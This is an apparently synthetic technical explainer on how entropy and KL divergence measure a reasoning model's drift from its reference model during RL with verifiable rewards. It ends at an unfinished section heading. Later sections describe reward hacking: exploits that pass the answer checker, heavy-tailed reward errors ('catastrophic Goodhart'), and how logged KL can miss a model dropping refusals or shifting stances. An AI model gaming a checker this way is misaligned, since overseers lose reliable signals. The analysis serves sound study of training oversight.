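# Entropy and KL divergence as measures of drift from the pretrained model in reasoning reinforcement learning

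## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, and what entropy and KL are

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Laboratories make them by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct ones. Engineers track several measures during training, including two that describe the model's output probabilities. Policy entropy measures how uncertain the model is, on average, about the next piece of text it will write. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, called the reference model.

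Training logs often show entropy falling and KL rising. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert presents as healthy a public run on a 7-billion-parameter model in which reward climbed over about a million attempts while KL rose and then fluctuated. Such a model may have lost only some alternative ways of setting out an algebra problem, or it may also have lost some of its earlier tendencies to recommend or refuse things on unrelated topics. Interpreting the log requires knowing how entropy and KL are computed and which model the trained one is compared with.

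### From base model to verifiable rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; a program samples one, appends it, and repeats. Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is called the base model, and its distribution over responses is called the pretrained prior. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

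Most developers then apply instruction tuning. They first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They often then use preference optimisation, which shifts the model towards responses that people prefer. In one form of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network called the reward model learns to predict people's ratings and supplies the score.

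Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a known one. For code, the program runs tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model R1-Zero only for correct answers and for placing its reasoning inside designated tags. It avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen their errors exploited during large-scale training. R1-Zero started directly from a base model, with no instruction tuning, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1, the more readable successor, had nearly the same reward but started from a model that DeepSeek had first fine-tuned on thousands of conversational examples.

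### One training step

R1-Zero's algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified form of the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In this literature the language model under training is the policy, written π. One GRPO step in the R1-Zero run took 32 questions, with 16 responses to each that the policy had sampled. The checking program gave every response a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turned the rewards into advantages by comparing each response with the others in its group:

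$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. Every token in a response gets the whole response's advantage, including tokens that made no difference to the answer.

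The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others. For each token the algorithm tracks the ratio ρ between its probability under the new policy and its probability under the old policy that wrote the response. In the version that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, set out before modifying it, a token with ratio ρ and advantage A contributes this amount to the objective:

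$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The algorithm averages these amounts within each response, then across the group, and adjusts the model to increase the result. The clip function limits the ratio to between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is usually 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable as it was, a further rise adds nothing to the average, so the token stops contributing to the update. The same happens to a token with negative advantage when its ratio falls below 0.8. The last term is the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. After the update, the policy generates new responses and the cycle repeats.

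### Policy entropy

At each position in a response, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_{a}\pi(a\,|\,\text{prompt and text so far})\,\log\pi(a\,|\,\text{prompt and text so far})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum when every token is equally likely. To get one number for the whole policy, *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages $H_t$ over the tokens of each response y, and then over prompts x and the responses that the policy samples for them:

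$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t\Big]$$

Policy entropy, as defined by this formula, measures how spread out one policy's choices are at one moment. It doesn't compare the policy with a second model, and two policies can have the same entropy while favouring different tokens. The formula also depends on the prompt set $\mathcal{D}$. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy estimated on the training questions carries over well to unseen data such as test sets, though this leaves open what happens on prompts of an entirely different kind.

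Engineers watch entropy because it bears on exploration. In their first GRPO runs, Yu and colleagues saw it drop quickly until some groups of sampled responses were nearly identical, a failure called entropy collapse. Identical responses earn identical rewards, so the advantage formula gives no signal about which attempts are better. Very high entropy is also a bad sign, since Yu and colleagues associate it with gibberish and repetition.

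### KL divergence

KL compares two distributions, and the order matters. The form in the GRPO objective is the reverse KL, which averages over responses from the policy:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

It is large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The forward KL swaps the two roles:

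$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

KL(reference ‖ policy) is large when the policy has dropped responses that the reference model would still give. The two directions generally give different values, so KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although people call it one, as Lambert points out.

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the reverse KL from samples. It takes a response generated by the policy, computes its log-probability under both models, and subtracts one from the other. Some code sums the differences over the whole response, while other code averages them per token. These conventions give very different values. For example, an average of 0.05 nats per token over a 10,000-token response is a total of 500 nats. KL values from different laboratories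 are therefore hard to compare without knowing which convention each used.

### Three tokens

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how the numbers come apart. Let the reference model give them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats.

If training swaps the first and last probabilities, the policy gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The most probable token has changed, but the entropy is still 1.03 because the formula adds the same three terms in a different order. The reverse KL is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.183 + 0 + 0.458 = 0.275.

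| Policy | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (the reference itself) | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1.609 | infinite |

A policy that always picks the first token has zero entropy and a reverse KL of ln(1/0.5), or 0.693. A policy that always picks the third token also has zero entropy, but its reverse KL is 1.609, because the reference model gave that token only 0.2. In the first case training has sharpened a preference that the reference model already had; in the second it has overturned one. Only KL separates the two cases. The forward KL is infinite in both, since the policy never produces two tokens that the reference model would. (That the two directions agree in the second row is an accident of the swap.)

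When entropy has collapsed, the logged KL can be well below the true KL because it is estimated from samples. GRPO as DeepSeek used it averages $x-\log x-1$ over samples instead of the plain log difference, where x is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. This expression is never negative, and for the swapped policy it averages to 0.275, which is the correct KL. For a policy that picks the first token practically every time, x is 0.5 on nearly every sample, so the expression gives 0.5 + 0.693 − 1, or 0.193, while the true KL is close to 0.693. The missing half nat comes from very rare samples of the other two tokens. Each would add an enormous term, but an ordinary batch will not contain one.

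### Clipping and the KL penalty limit different things

Clipping compares the new policy with the policy that generated the current batch of responses, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which may be thousands of updates old. People often confuse the two limits, partly because PPO also has a version with a KL penalty, but that penalty compares successive policies. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proves that a penalty of this kind, with a coefficient that varies from sample to sample, reproduces the gradient of clipping exactly. The result concerns the size of one step and doesn't bound the distance from the model at the start of training.

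Clipping limits changes in a token's probability within each round of sampling, but these changes can accumulate over many rounds. With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in one round before clipping removes it from the update. If its probability rises by the same factor in each of twenty rounds, it ends at 0.38. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or about 650 rounds given DeepSeek's batch sizes.

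Even for one step, clipping is a loose limit. It removes the incentive to push a token further but does not pull the token back, and it applies only to tokens that the old policy sampled. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A rare token that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the permitted range, though hardly any probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808, just inside the range, though 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. Developers also choose very different settings. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek-AI set ε to 10, which lets a token become eleven times as probable before clipping takes effect.

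The KL penalty discourages total departure from the reference model but does not cap it. At the β of 0.001 that DeepSeek used, one more nat of KL lowers the objective by only 0.001, while advantages are around one, so a policy can still move far from the reference if it gains enough reward. The penalty covers the whole run only if the reference model stays fixed. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, reasoning that over thousands of steps the policy can move far from the initial reference and needs room to explore. At each replacement the KL falls to zero although the model has not changed, so the KL curve shows only the departure since the last replacement. R1-Zero had 26 reference models in succession. Other recipes, including DAPO, have no KL penalty, although a laboratory can still log KL in such a run.

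### Inherited values

A model might lose its values during reasoning training. Here, "values" means what a model tends to recommend, refuse and prefer, because this behaviour can be tested. Inherited values are those tendencies before reasoning training begins. This definition does not require a model to hold beliefs or want anything.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a similar idea. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, sampled five responses to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Two of them checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. A model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities over the questions on that topic and the model's own responses. Policy entropy is also an average over prompts and the policy's own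 responses, but RLVR runs log it for questions with checkable answers. A policy could therefore, in principle, change its stance on immigration without any change in the logged entropy or KL.

Such tendencies can come from pretraining text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words to do with agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words to do with communion, meaning roughly warmth and ties to others. The instruction-tuned models they were built on showed the same difference, as did the original pretrained models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested cause and effect by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training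 weakened these effects but did not remove them.

They can also come from alignment training. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama base model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. The probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, neutrality hardly changed and support rose by 0.15. Preference optimisation afterwards generally had a smaller effect, though one method shifted support on climate change by 0.27. The experiments started from finished base models, so they cannot measure how much pretraining had contributed.

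A reference model reflects whatever mixture of these influences it has absorbed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the reference as typically the original pretrained model, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes it as typically the base model or the fine-tuned one. If the reference is a base model, KL measures departure from the pretrained prior on the logged prompts. If it is an instruction-tuned model, KL measures departure from that model, which can give a different result. Suppose the base model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and instruction tuning changes these to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If reasoning training then restores the original probabilities, the logged KL is 0.275 even though the policy matches the pretrained prior, and if reasoning training changes nothing, the logged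 KL is zero even though the policy's KL from the pretrained prior is still 0.275.

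## What entropy and KL can show in theory

A reward and a KL penalty together determine a single optimal policy, whose exact form is easy to derive. That form shows which of the reference model's behaviours perfect optimisation would preserve, and how much KL divergence a given gain in accuracy requires. Entropy has no comparable link to the reference model.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

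Take a single prompt, ignore clipping, and let r(y) be the reward for response y. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Now define a new distribution π\*. Multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

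Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms in log π_ref cancel and leave

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and KL is zero only when two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only optimum. Lambert calls π\* the reward-tilted reference. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to show that any other policy falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL from π\*.

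For the three-token reference model with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the third token has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. With β at 1, the third token's weight grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × 2.718, or 0.544. Dividing by Z = 1.344 gives a policy of 0.372, 0.223 and 0.405. With β at 0.1, the third token's probability is 0.9998. The first two tokens keep their 5:3 ratio in both cases because their rewards are equal.

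*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior over responses, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π\* is the posterior. The proof assumes that rewards are never positive and sets β to 1, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If r is the log-probability that a sentence is inoffensive, π\* is the reference model's distribution conditional on the sentence being inoffensive. Any reward with an upper limit can be made to fit these assumptions by dividing it by β and then subtracting a large enough constant. The subtraction changes Z but not π\*.

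On this interpretation, β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a weak penalty to an observation treated as certain, and a strong penalty to a modest update. With no penalty there is no posterior, and the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

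Training only approximates the Bayesian update, since the network may be unable to represent π\* and the optimiser may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account is of little help in choosing β and doesn't yet explain why reward in earlier experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL.

The prior is whichever model serves as the reference. When a developer replaces the reference during a run, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps, each posterior becomes the next prior. If every stage reached its optimum, k stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/β), the same factor as a single stage with a coefficient of β/k. Each replacement therefore weakens the penalty for drifting from the first reference model.

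### Right-or-wrong rewards

When correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct response by the same factor, so any two correct responses keep the same relative probability. If the reference model produces an algebraic solution nine times as often as a geometric one, and both are correct, the optimal policy also produces it nine times as often.

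Suppose the base model serves as the reference and answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The coefficient β then determines how accurate the optimal policy is and how far it lies from the base model:

| β | Accuracy at the optimum | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | practically 100% | 2.30 |

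The KL levels off at ln 10, or 2.30 nats. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution at this limit. It is the base model's distribution with the wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the correct ones rescaled to add up to 1. Of all distributions that produce only correct responses, it has the smallest KL from the base model. Rescaling divides the probability of each correct response by the base model's success rate, here 0.1. Each correct response therefore becomes ten times as probable, and the log-ratio between the two models is ln 10 for each of them.

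For any policy that is always right on this question, the KL splits exactly in two:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\ln 10+\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{filtered}})$$

Accuracy requires the 2.30 nats, and any drift above that is not required by the reward. If a policy always repeats one correct response, and the base model gave that response a probability of 0.05, the KL is ln 20, or 3.00 nats, of which 0.69 are unnecessary. If the probability was 0.001, the KL is 6.91 nats, of which 4.61 are unnecessary. The required amount is 0.69 nats on a prompt that the base model answers correctly half the time and 4.61 on one it answers correctly 1% of the time, so computing it for a whole run requires the base model's success rate on each prompt.

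A long response can drift much further than its gain in accuracy requires. If a 10,000-token response has a total KL of 500 nats, going from 10% to 100% accuracy would account for only 2.30 of them. Lambert notes that learning from its own samples biases a policy towards solutions with small KL, but a weak KL penalty adds little to that bias. With β at 0.001, a policy 100 nats from the optimum, π\*, falls only 0.1 short of the best value, which is as much as it would gain by getting one more answer in ten right. The formula for π\* is therefore a poor predictor of where a run with a small β will end. At β = 0 it can't predict the endpoint at all, because every policy that is always right earns the same reward.

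Unnecessary drift may consist entirely of changes in layout or phrasing. Required drift can also change habits, if they are correlated with correctness. Suppose 40% of the base model's responses to a problem contain text questioning the first attempt, but 80% of its correct responses do. Keeping only the correct responses then raises the habit's frequency from 40% to 80%, without changing the relative probabilities of any two correct responses.

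### Entropy does not contain the reference model

The definition of KL separates into two sums:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}-H(\pi)$$

Cross-entropy measures how improbable the policy's responses are, on average, under the reference model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the same identity to relate KL penalties to entropy bonuses, which reward a policy for being uncertain. The identity holds per token or per response, as long as both quantities use the same convention.

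Only the cross-entropy term in the KL depends on the pretrained model, which is why always picking the first of the three tokens and always picking the third give different KLs but the same entropy. Entropy is not a distance from the pretrained model, because such a distance would be zero at that model, positive everywhere else, and different if the model changed. Entropy is instead lowest for any policy that has become certain, whatever the pretrained model was like.

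Entropy can even fall while a policy moves back towards its reference model. Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where its entropy is 1.03 and its KL from the reference model is 0.275. If it moves to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, its entropy drops to 0.94 and its KL drops to 0.02. Someone tracking only entropy would see the policy narrowing but could not tell that it had almost returned to the reference model.

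Entropy alone gives the KL divergence for only one reference, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With V tokens, the cross-entropy to this reference is ln V for any policy, so the KL is ln V − H. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ln V is 11.5 nats. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty towards random text. It keeps the policy spread out but doesn't pull it back towards the base model.

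If the policy's entropy on a fixed set of prompts clearly differs from the reference model's entropy on the same prompts, the two models no longer have the same distribution. Matching entropies don't show whether the distribution has changed, because different distributions can have the same entropy.

### How much change a given KL allows

KL does limit how far a behaviour can spread. Divide the responses to one prompt into those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Say the reference model shows it with probability p and the policy with probability q. The chain rule for KL, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use in one of their proofs, splits the total into a part due to the changed frequencies and a part due to changes within each group. The second part is never negative, so

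$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Raising a behaviour from 0.1% to 50% of responses needs at least 0.5 ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.999) = 3.107 − 0.346 = 2.76 nats on that prompt. The minimum applies when training multiplies all responses with the behaviour by one factor and all the rest by another. Any other change costs more. The same inequality gives the highest frequency that a known KL permits:

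| KL on the prompt (nats) | Behaviour the reference shows 0.1% of the time | Behaviour the reference shows 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | at most 0.8% | at most 57% |
| 0.1 | at most 3.7% | at most 72% |
| 1 | at most 22% | up to 100% |
| 2.76 | at most 50% | up to 100% |
| 6.91 | up to 100% | up to 100% |

A small KL on a prompt therefore limits how much the model's responses to that prompt can have changed. At 0.01 nats, a response that the reference model almost never gives is still rare. But the frequency of a stance that the reference model takes half the time could have shifted by seven percentage points, which may matter if the stance is political.

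Training logs report KL averaged over many prompts, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the behaviour rises from 0.1% to 50% of responses on only 1 in 1,000 prompts, and nothing else changes. The average KL need only be 2.76/1,000, or 0.0028 nats. An average of 0.01 nats could include 10 nats on those prompts, which is more than enough to raise the behaviour from 0.1% to 100% of responses. If the relevant prompts are missing from the training set, the logged KL contains no information about them.

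Averaging over tokens dilutes the figure in the same way. In a 1,000-token response, a total of 2.76 nats is 0.0028 nats per token, even on the affected prompt. A slight change of style could produce a much larger total, since 0.05 nats at each of the 1,000 tokens adds up to 50 nats. This is possible because KL adds up changes in probability wherever they occur, while a model can reverse its recommendation by changing a single word.

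*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the majority answer among the samples earns the reward. A policy can earn full reward by giving the same answer every time, and it can do this with little KL by changing only the answer tokens. If the reasoning collapses as well, the KL grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length, provided that a fixed fraction of positions each change by some minimum amount. The proposed remedy leaves the answer tokens out of both the reward's gradient and the KL term.

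### The direction of KL

The frequency bound is very different for gaining a behaviour than for losing one. Setting q to zero gives the minimum reverse KL for removing a behaviour, −ln(1−p). If the reference model refuses a certain request 10% of the time, a policy can stop refusing it altogether with a reverse KL of only 0.105 nats. Even a refusal rate of 50% can fall to zero with a reverse KL of 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite in both cases. Reverse KL, the direction recorded in training logs, is therefore a poor way to detect the loss of minority behaviours.

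*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy flexible enough to match a target distribution can cover all of its modes, meaning its separate regions of high probability, by minimising either forward or reverse KL. The usual summary, given in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that minimising forward KL to the target tends to cover all the modes, while minimising reverse KL may settle on one. The paper shows that this intuition depends on a policy too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks.

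A forward-KL penalty changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant larger than the maximum reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation assumes that β is positive, that rewards are finite and that the reference model can produce at least one response with the maximum reward. For the question that the base model gets right 10% of the time, with β at 0.1, this optimum is right 91% of the time, against 99.96% under the reverse penalty. It keeps more of the wrong answers. Among the correct ones it preserves the base model's odds, just as the reverse penalty does.

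### Estimating KL from samples

All these results concern the true KL, while a log contains an estimate. Practitioners use three common formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3, where x is again the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's:

$$k_1=-\log x,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log x)^2,\qquad k_3=x-1-\log x$$

The first, k1, is the plain log difference, and the third, k3, is the expression that DeepSeek used in GRPO. Single values of k1 can be negative, and so can its average over a small batch, although KL itself never is. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes k2 as a good but biased estimator. k3 avoids the bias by adding x − 1 to k1. As long as the policy can produce everything the reference model can, the expected value of x under the policy is exactly 1, because multiplying each x by the policy's probability gives back the reference probabilities,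 which sum to 1. Adding x − 1 therefore leaves the expected value of k1 unchanged. It also makes every value non-negative, since log x is never more than x − 1.

For a policy of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and a reference model of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three formulas give:

| Sampled token | Policy probability | x | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
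| Third | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 0.420 | 0.316 |
| Average | | | 0.275 | 0.294 | 0.275 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The true KL is 0.275. Here k3 is clearly the best choice because it is unbiased and its standard deviation is less than a third of k1's. Once the policy has nearly collapsed, k1 varies less than k3. For a policy of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the true KL is 0.60, and the standard deviation is 0.54 for k1 and 2.97 for k3. The value for k3 is so large because of rare tokens, which small batches usually miss. The average of k2 is 0.32, about half the true value, and more samples don't remove this bias.

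*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a different remedy, a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which computes the KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response instead of using only the sampled token. This removes part of the noise but gives no information about prompts that weren't sampled. Noise also matters in the rare-prompt example, where a standard deviation of 0.72 leaves a standard error of 0.007 even with 10,000 samples, more than twice the 0.0028 nats to be detected.

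The samples must also come from the policy being evaluated. According to PyTorch's documentation, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only for tokens drawn from that policy. On other tokens, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL. This matters whenever a lab makes several updates from one batch, because after the first update the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses.

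An estimator of the KL can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. If the code adds k3 to the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, the gradient for each sample is (1 − x)∇log π. When this is averaged over the policy's samples, the first term is zero because probabilities add up to 1. The second term becomes −Σ π_ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL. Differentiating k2 the same way gives the gradient of the reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimator. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have ended up with the forward KL by accident. In a run that uses k3 this way, the logged value estimates the reverse KL while the penalty acts on the forward KL.

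*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL in experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

### Objectives whose optimum is already collapsed

Loss of diversity looks like a fault of the optimiser, or a sign that the penalty was too weak. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the objective itself often specifies a collapsed policy. They compare two responses at the optimum of the reverse-KL objective, where Z cancels:

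$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model finds two responses equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable. An entropy bonus has the same effect. If the rewards are equal, the odds between the two responses stay the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. So a correct solution that the reference model rarely gives stays rare relative to common correct ones. *SAGE* (2026) also says that training with a reverse-KL penalty neglects rare but valid lines of reasoning.

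β does have a role when a common response earns less than a rare one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two groups of responses earn 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the optimum switches from the common group to the better one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

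These statements are about the global optimum, and they use a strict definition of diversity, under which every high-reward response must have high probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* seems to conclude the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference model does. Both results follow from the same formula, and they are compatible because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ has nonzero probability but will almost certainly never be sampled.

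The equal-reward case doesn't explain everything that happens in training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either a 1 or a 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers, mostly 1, which the base model preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's odds between the two numbers. Unless those odds were already extreme, training must have moved the policy further from the base model than the optimum required.

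Kruszewski and colleagues think that the target preserves enough diversity, but that minimising reverse KL towards it concentrates the policy on part of it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that KL can counteract this but needs careful tuning. Its analysis assumes idealised learning dynamics. The explanations are compatible, since a run can have a narrow target and training can still make the policy narrower than that target.

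As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good responses equally probable at the optimum. With this change, many runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. However, a more diverse policy can be further from the base model. If 90% of the base model's valid answers were 1 and 10% were 2, a policy that always answers 1 would have zero entropy and a KL divergence of 0.105 nats from that distribution. A policy that answers 1 and 2 equally often would have the maximum entropy, 0.693 nats, but a larger KL divergence of 0.511 nats.

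### Rewards with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues show that whether a small KL guarantees little harm from a flawed reward depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the true value is light-tailed, such policies are in the limit no more useful than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

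The proof uses a policy that makes very rare, high-reward responses more likely, though still rare. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, so rewards above 100,000 have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Raising that probability to 1 in 10,000 adds at least 100,000/10,000 = 10 to the average reward. By the frequency bound, this requires a KL of only about 0.0024 nats. With a higher reward threshold, the same gain requires even less KL. For such a reward the optimum π\* doesn't exist, because Z is infinite at every β.

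This theorem doesn't require error and true value to be independent. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which holds for language models. A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is therefore an idealisation for rewards that reach very large values. It shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more often increase reward and KL together.

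Kwa and colleagues' positive theorem needs stronger conditions. Weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit if the true value and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, the true value has no upper limit, and the total reward has a continuous distribution. They say that independence seems to fail in practice.

They also examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. A search for texts with extreme rewards found none that would make the exploit possible at low KL divergence. Using the best one in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

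A reward of 0 or 1 rules out catastrophic Goodhart, because no rare response can earn a huge reward, but a policy can still exploit the checker. Suppose 10% of the base model's responses are right and 0.1% are exploits, meaning wrong responses that pass the checker. The filtered distribution keeps the ratio between the two, so about 1% of its responses are exploits. A policy that produces only exploits earns the same reward, with a KL of at least 6.91 nats against 2.29 for the filtered distribution. At a β of 0.001, the extra KL lowers the objective by about 0.005.

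## How published training recipes use or drop the KL penalty

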